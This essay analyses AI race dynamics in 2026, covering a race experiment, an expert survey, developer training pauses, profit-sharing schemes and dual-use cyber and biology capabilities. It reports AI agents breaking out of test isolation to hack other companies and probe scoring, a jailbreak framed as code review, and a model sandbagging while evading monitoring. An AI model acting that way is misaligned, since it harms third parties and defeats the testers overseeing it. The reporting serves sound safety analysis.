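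The rival's last move mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The pre-registered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, gives a smaller effect. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the odds are about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

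The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but in the fullest regression this pattern is clear only when both players had just chosen Safe. In that case, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). If a player had just chosen Unsafe, each step ahead was associated with odds about a fifth higher. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so confirming them would take a new experiment.

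### From volunteers to companies

The game is a poor model of a race to AGI because its loser is immune to disaster, whereas a company that came second to a developer whose AI caused a catastrophe would suffer from it too. This immunity makes coming second the safer position in the game. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe will tie and can expect 6.8 units each. If one of them instead opens with Safe and then copies the other, that player finishes half a step behind and misses the prize, but keeps about 16.6 units on average.

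The game also leaves out the hazard externality, because setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because nobody played the same game without a rival for comparison.

The experiment's setting also differed from the one company executives face. The players were strangers who could not talk to each other, had two minutes for each move and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Executives have boards, lawyers and reputations, and they rarely see how careful their rivals are being.

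The game does offer some evidence that people take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking, whether or not they like risk. If executives do the same, one developer's visible restraint or haste might spread to others. The experiment makes this plausible but gives little indication of how strong the effect would be in an industry where the prize is worth billions.

### What the experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

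The experts rated the harm that 24 kinds of risk might cause over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

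Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest on the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put its chance of leading to catastrophe at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 7 percent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

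These numbers come from fewer experts than the study's title suggests. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five they chose most often. People who study racing may understand it better than others, or they may have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

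The probabilities are also hard to compare with those in the race models, because a $100 billion loss would be a very large accident, while the catastrophe in Gan's model wipes out every developer. Competition is also a cause of other harms rather than a separate kind of harm. One participant traced severe scenarios to companies cutting corners on safety and feeling pressure to deploy. The 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics therefore overlaps with the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, and adding them would count some disasters twice.

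In written comments, some experts explained why they expected modest measures to help. One thought developers could easily reduce racing by forming a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would set minimum standards and police one another. The same expert was less sure about competition between states. Another compared AI with the car and chemical industries and expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable.

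The drop from 16.6 to 7 percent fits the more hopeful comment, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall and the scenario was so brief that each expert may have pictured different policies. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do. The survey and the experiment are not entirely independent, since Han is also one of the Delphi study's many authors.

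I take the survey as evidence that specialists consider racing a serious danger and think something can be done about it, but it can't show whether they are right. The panel also finished its work in November 2025, before the incidents that changed the debate.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

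METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The blogger thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered the access only after the attack.

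Other developers soon reported incidents too. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. On 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. None of the incidents reported since July had significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

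The four companies may have made similar mistakes within a few months because racing made them careless, or because containing capable agents is a new and difficult problem. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know whether staff had asked for more time or stricter isolation before the tests, and whether managers had refused because of a competitor.

The incidents are more informative about what developers do once a danger has become public.

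### Who slowed down in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered training aimed at deployment, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

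In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began on 20 September.

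OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before restarting. Outsiders could confirm only part of the wider security effort. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, said on 22 October that they had found several more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

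On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Halting the rollout was probably a bigger sacrifice than losing 11 days of training, since the company had already paid to develop the model and now could not sell it as planned.

The pauses stopped new products only briefly. Google released a series of Gemini 4 models starting in October, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their new flagships in November. OpenAI's came less than two months after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra.

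Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts on human intentions and values) and the security of its weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model). He denies that a safety or security incident prompted the delay.

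Anthropic backed the announcement with other changes. It had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment. It was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that train and run its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also postponed some launches and held back full internal use of one advanced model for more testing. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using new models to help build later ones.

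Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its research on a smaller scale, so its next model may end up less than six weeks late.

### Can developers slow down despite their rivals?

These events can be read as evidence that developers can slow down unilaterally even in a close race. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic gave up six weeks. OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

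The less hopeful reading is that developers slow down only after an incident, and only briefly, while their rivals carry on. OpenAI's pauses fit this reading well, since both followed incidents and the September pause ended as soon as the company had made its repairs. Anthropic paused its training environments the same summer it found that its own models had broken into three organisations.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against the less hopeful reading, because by Amodei's account no incident caused it. But it came after four months of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents could have raised the company's general standard of safety, and so contributed to the delay even if none of them directly caused it.

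Gan's model gives another reason for caution. A racing developer in the model has already balanced the benefit of another month against the drawbacks, so a short delay leaves it almost no worse off overall. If one of three evenly matched developers in his baseline finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33 to about 31 percent, and the extra safety work would make up for most of that loss. The net loss grows faster as the delay gets longer. So a company could delay for six weeks without having escaped the competitive pressure at all. A delay of a year or more while rivals pressed on would be much harder to reconcile with racing.

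Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If he is right, a head start is worth more than Gan assumes, and Anthropic gave up more than this calculation implies. The value Gan assigns to a head start is too uncertain to rule that out.

### Other reasons to wait

Companies can also have commercial reasons to delay, most clearly to protect model weights. If a rival or a foreign government stole Anthropic's next model, the company could lose much of its lead, so it would have reason to tighten security first even if it cared only about winning. OpenAI's repairs also make commercial sense, because a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. Alignment work is harder to explain by commercial motives, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

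Anthropic's stock-market listing could have made the delay either easier or harder. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record, according to KTVU. It announced the delay 11 days later. With that much money, it could afford to wait more easily than a company that still had to impress investors. A reputation for caution might also help it with regulators and large customers. But new shareholders seldom welcome news that the next product will be late.

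If the chips for the next training run were not ready in November, Anthropic would have lost little by delaying. If they were ready, it could have used them to serve customers. The revenue might have covered part of the cost of the pause if demand for its frontier models grew as fast as demand for OpenAI's did in 2026. There is no direct evidence that a chip shortage caused the delay. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical staff to safety work also counts against that explanation, at least if they stay there once training begins.

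### Evidence that would settle it

Records of how the companies used their compute would help most. An assessor with access to Anthropic's systems could check whether chips for the new run were available in November, what they were used for instead, and whether training later sped up to make up the lost time. Dated internal documents could show whether the company made the decision to wait before or after its listing, and which safety standards it had failed to meet.

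Other developers' behaviour also matters. In the experiment, players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. If OpenAI and Google also postponed large training runs in the months after Anthropic's announcement, that would suggest restraint can spread, provided they had no incidents of their own to explain the delay. If they brought their runs forward, that would support the fear that developers take advantage of a rival's caution. Rivals can only respond to what they can see, however, and OpenAI did not announce the end of its September pause until three weeks after restarting.

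It would also help to see a developer slow down while clearly behind, because a leader can give up a few weeks and stay in front, but a developer in third place would fall further back.

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative if its safety and security work goes badly. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on that work, Daily Sabah reports. Extending it while competitors released stronger models would be much better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will be able to tell whether it met its standard or lowered it only if they know what the standard was.

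## What profit sharing can and cannot do for safety

Profit sharing could change what a company gains by finishing first, which Anthropic's six-week delay did not do. Most people who propose profit sharing have other aims, such as helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Whether a scheme also makes development safer depends on which profits it takes and who controls the money.

### The windfall clause

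The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a windfall clause, according to EA Forum's *windfall clause*, a short reference entry. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out the details. A company signs a binding contract, long before it has any such profits, to donate part of them if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. The yardstick is the company's annual pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of all countries. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer these rates as an illustration:

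| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this band |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets. A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would owe 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. Profits count as a windfall once they reach 1 percent of world output, which no company is known to have achieved. Apple earned about 0.06 percent in 2018, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1 percent. The small payments below the windfall level are meant to get the company used to paying and to give a court evidence that the company intended to be bound.

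The money would go to a separate organisation that is a party to the contract. O'Keefe and his co-authors sketch three versions: a fund whose expert managers pay for the most cost-effective projects to improve human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that pays for AI projects in areas such as health and infrastructure.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then have to give away $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year and weighted by that 1 percent chance, the promise costs about $650 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return the company could gain goodwill, attract researchers who care about its conduct, and lower the risk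 that a government will seize it or tax it heavily.

Profit sharing has an odd precedent in the atomic bomb project. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from the project that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

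The contract would have to withstand lawsuits from shareholders and attempts by the company's own lawyers to find loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and that shareholders would have only three years from then to challenge it. To limit loopholes, the contract could cover subsidiaries, and the proceeds of selling the AI to another company would count as profit.

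They are less confident about what happens after a windfall. A company that owed this much would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might find loopholes or bribe officials to avoid paying. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

### Profit caps and public stakes

OpenAI once had its own profit-sharing rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. O'Keefe and his co-authors cite this cap as a precedent for the clause. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit behind OpenAI received a stake of about 26 percent in it.

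In 2026 attention moved to public stakes in AI companies. On 5 June President Trump said the federal government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested. A few weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

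In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value Altman's plan at about $800 billion across six companies. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise roughly $1.4 trillion over a decade if their price rose by 10 percent a year. They consider this far too little for the government's needs, and say the same of Sanders' plan, a 50 percent tax on AI companies' shares. They want a permanent fund that spends from its returns, like Norway's.

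In October, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The company says that, with earlier commitments, about 20 percent of its shares will serve the public good. It had not said who would receive the fund's money, but it had ruled out lobbying and political campaigns.

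The government's plan was still only under discussion in the autumn. When *TIME* asked Trump whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He cited the government's stake in the chip maker Intel as a model. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of Intel and got no board seat.

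### How sharing could slow a race

Profit sharing can make a race safer by narrowing the gap between what winners and losers receive. Bova and colleagues study this using the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which developers trade safety for speed. The model's "enmity" parameter measures how much a developer minds a rival's success. The profit-sharing clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer gives up profits alone. Bova and colleagues also assume that no developer can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

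Let τ be the share of the prize that developers pledge, and v the value a developer places on a donated dollar compared with a dollar it keeps. (The paper works with 1 − v, which it calls donation enmity.) If the winner succeeds safely, the outcome is worth 1 − τ + τv to the winner and (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τv to a loser. The donated part, τv, is worth the same to both. Developers therefore behave as if their enmity had fallen to

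e(1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv).

The table applies this to the paper's standard case, a race between two developers who know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Each entry is the chance of disaster.

| Value of a donated dollar | Nothing pledged | Half pledged | Nine-tenths pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 60 cents | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| One dollar | 23% | 12% | 2% |

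If developers pledge all their profits and care at all about where the money goes, the risk falls to zero, because nobody gains by beating anyone else. If they don't care about the donations, the clause has no effect on safety, because it shrinks the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion and leaves cutting corners as tempting as before.

Companies should want to sign when the added safety is worth more to them than the lost profits. In the standard case, two developers who do not yet know who will lead both gain by pledging everything if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. But if they value it at 60 cents, pledging only half leaves them slightly worse off than having no clause, because they give up profits and still face much of the danger.

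Developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five developers, e = 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster without a clause is 83 percent. In that case, a developer gains by pledging everything even if it values a donated dollar at only slightly more than 3 cents.

### When the leader knows it is ahead

A developer may readily promise away its winnings when it doesn't know whether it will win, so Bova and his co-authors also consider clauses that developers negotiate after learning each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader in the standard case is ahead by 0.2, so it runs a 60 percent risk of disaster to stay in front. If it values donated money at 60 cents on the dollar, a clause that takes 71 percent of the prize lets it develop with complete safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. In general, a leader that is not yet completely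 safe can find a clause it prefers to having no clause if it values a donated dollar at 50 cents or more.

Bova and his co-authors conclude from results like this that developers would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed early. Their condition supports this only for dangerous races. In the standard case, with everything pledged and a donated dollar worth 60 cents, the leader gets 0.6 if it keeps its promise. It would do better without the clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens 72 percent of the time. In the five-developer race, the leader would want to leave only about 1 percent of the time.

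A leader is therefore most tempted to break its promise when it is comfortably ahead. Such races are fairly safe even without a clause, but the people due to receive the money would still lose it.

### Which profits a scheme has to take

Gan's race model, in which developers choose how fast to go, helps to show why the design of a levy matters. A racing developer in it accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least this much hazard:

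Nr + κ(N − 1)π, with π = Π/(Π + NB).

Π is the winner's prize and B is the value that every surviving developer keeps. Gan does not discuss profit sharing. The calculations below are new but use his formula and baseline values. They assume that developers place no value on money they give away.

With three developers and Π = 3B, π is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.50 and the bar is 0.75 + 15 × 0.50 = 8.25 percent a month. If the winner has to give away half its prize, Π falls to 1.5B and π to 1.5/(1.5 + 3) = 0.33. The bar drops to 5.75 percent a month, so developers accept delays they would otherwise refuse.

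| Share of the winner's prize given away | π | Bar, percent a month | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 8.25 | 75% |
| Half | 0.33 | 5.75 | between 53% and 75% |
| Two-thirds | 0.25 | 4.50 | 49% |
| All | 0 | 0.75 | 12% |

The probabilities are Gan's results for races with the same bar. He gives no probability for a bar of 5.75 percent, but his probability for a bar of 5 percent is 53 percent.

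Now suppose a government takes half of everything, B as well as Π. Then π is 1.5/(1.5 + 1.5) = 0.50, and the bar stays at 8.25 percent. Every developer is poorer, but winning is still worth four times as much as losing. For the same reason, the clause in Bova and colleagues' model has no effect when developers don't value donations.

Most of the schemes proposed in 2026 are flat in this sense. Altman's plan for a 5 percent stake in every AI company would take the same fraction from the winner as from everyone else, so by this arithmetic it would not slow the race. Neither would a 50 percent tax on shares or Anthropic's gift to its own fund. These schemes might still be good ways to spread the gains.

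The windfall clause takes a larger fraction of profits from bigger winners, but the effect is small at the illustrative rates. If the surviving developers each earned 0.5 percent of world output and the winner earned 2 percent, the clause would lower the bar from 8.25 percent to only about 7.7 percent. A scheme meant to slow the race would have to leave ordinary profits alone and take most of what the leader earns by being first. Those earnings would be hard to identify in a company's accounts.

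Such a levy would also discourage useful innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that some discouragement may be acceptable when the public bears much of the harm from new technology. They also say that their clause would barely affect today's incentives, because windfall profits are so unlikely. But this second reply weakens the safety case for the clause, because it implies that the clause would do little to discourage racing either.

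The effect should grow as companies come to expect a windfall, but they will also become less willing to sign. O'Keefe and his co-authors warned in 2020 that time was short. Boston 25 News reports that investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026. A promise to give away extreme profits is therefore probably no longer cheap for the leading developers.

### Power, prestige and control of the donations

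Besides making money, a winner decides how the most capable AI in the world is used, and its founders become famous. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that their clause shares profits but not control. If two-thirds of the prize in the worked example were power and prestige, giving away half the money would lower the bar only to about 7.6 percent.

A fund could share control as well as profit by holding voting shares and letting the public decide how to vote them. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect company directors to fight this, for example with "poison pills", rules that make it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. The Intel deal avoided that fight by leaving control with the board, and a stake in an AI company on the same terms would give the public money but little say over safety.

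Profit sharing could even make the race worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that the clause would mainly benefit the management of the winning company. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of the company gets 10 percent of the winnings. With a clause that gives away half, he keeps 5 percent, but if he can choose the recipients, he also directs another 50 percent. Someone who cares more about influence than personal wealth might race harder to control that money.

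In the worked example, if the winner gives away half of its prize but controls the donations, and values each dollar it directs at 80 cents, the bar falls only from 8.25 percent to 7.9, instead of to 5.75. If it values them at more than a dollar, the bar rises above 8.25 percent and the clause speeds up the race.

The obvious remedy is to put independent trustees in charge of the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues mostly do this in their designs. But they also suggest letting companies influence the spending to persuade them to sign, which brings back some of the problem. Anthropic's fund is a good test of this objection because it is an entity within the company, and Anthropic had not yet explained how the fund would be governed when it announced it.

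### Broken promises and failures before success

OpenAI's cap lasted only until the company restructured. A windfall clause should be harder to undo because an outside recipient could sue for the money it is owed. O'Keefe et al. argue that courts are very reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party. This protection depends on whether courts can still enforce their rulings against a company that has just built AGI.

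Companies that never sign pose another problem. Investors might prefer them because they could keep all their profits, which would make it harder for the more public-spirited developers to raise money. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose paying the recipients in shares instead of cash, so that a signatory could still offer new investors a better claim on its profits. That might help with investors, but a foreign developer outside the agreement would still have the full profits to race for.

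A more basic objection is that the money arrives only after success, so it does nothing to prevent thefts or accidents before then. Supporters can answer that the promise of a share affects behaviour beforehand, as it does in the race models. But even in those models, profit sharing removes only the contest for the prize, and developers still ignore the danger they create for one another.

A company that signs the clause might feel that it has done its duty and can relax elsewhere. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that this could happen but still think the clause is worthwhile. They offer no evidence on how large the effect would be.

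### Fairness and political support

The case for sharing profits does not depend on whether it improves safety. If AGI is built, people everywhere will have lived with the risk, including those who never used it. Taxpayers also paid for much of the basic research and for the engineers' education. An extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich shareholder, and workers whose jobs disappear will have done nothing to deserve it. O'Keefe and his co-authors add that ordinary taxes would mostly benefit the countries where AI companies are based, whereas a windfall clause could pay people anywhere.

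Sharing could also build support for restraint. A public fund with equal stakes in every developer gains nothing when one overtakes another, and it loses everything in a catastrophe that wipes them all out. Its owners should therefore favour a common rule over a race. Voters who expect a share whichever company wins may also be more patient than voters who expect to lose their jobs and get nothing. (A state could likewise offer other states a share of the benefits in return for their restraint, but that is a different bargain.)

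Profit sharing could also easily turn people against delay, because delay postpones their dividends. One reason O'Keefe and his co-authors give for companies to sign is that people who expect to benefit from a company's success may press governments to leave it alone. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

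Trump argues that public stakes would make Americans rich and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He also firmly opposes slowing AI development. CoinGape reports that in September, when Altman and Amodei were both calling for a slowdown, he rejected the idea and cited competition with China.

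## Capabilities that serve both defence and attack

Profit sharing changes what a developer gains by winning, but it does not control how people use the winner's model. Developers have mostly responded to the danger of misuse by giving different users different versions of a model. This gives defenders a few months to prepare, but it also denies many of them access.

### Why a simple ban or a simple release fails

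To ban harmful uses, a developer has to distinguish them from useful ones, and the requests can look the same. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order because of a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. According to Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*, the jailbreak involved asking the model to read code and find its flaws. Programmers make the same request when they want their own code checked, and the wording rarely shows who owns the code or what the person will do with the answer.

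Developers also can't easily leave out a model's ability to find flaws, because a model without it would probably be a worse programmer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

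Training a frontier model takes enormous compute, but anyone who has its parameters can copy and run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long simulated attack at about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it can no longer ban a user, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

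### What the cyber tests measured

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. In the narrower kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The hardest of these tasks normally require a person with at least ten years' experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

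The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

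AISI tracks the trend by estimating the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

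These estimates become unreliable at the top end. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can't measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task to keep results comparable over the years, which understates what recent models can do.

The ranges, however, are easier than many real networks. They have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

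OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on better-protected targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI ran or commissioned these tests, and breaking a browser is different from getting past a security team that is watching. The results from spring 2026 are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models could do by the end of the year. None of these tests measures how much damage real attackers would do.

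Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That counts against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show what would happen if anyone could use such a model without safeguards.

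### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

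Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). A larger share of AI users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

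In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers that chance, to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large average benefit for these beginners using these models, but weak evidence that they got no benefit.

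Results from question-and-answer tests are more worrying. In December 2025 AISI reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. However, Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

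The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. It therefore provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about what trained biologists could do with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The setting was also easier than reality in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process, so someone who succeeded would still have been far from making a weapon.

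According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

### How developers restrict access

A developer first has to find out what its model can do. OpenAI tested Astra with benchmarks and human experts. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

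Low scores on tests for dangerous abilities deserve less trust than high ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring.

The developer next compares the results with levels defined in its safety framework. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at this level.

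A model at a high level is then released in stages. OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying customers due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. The public version could review code for security problems but not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

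Anthropic restricts access through its paired Fable and Mythos models. It first offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to TechSpot, when a Fable 5 user makes a high-risk request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system refuses or passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

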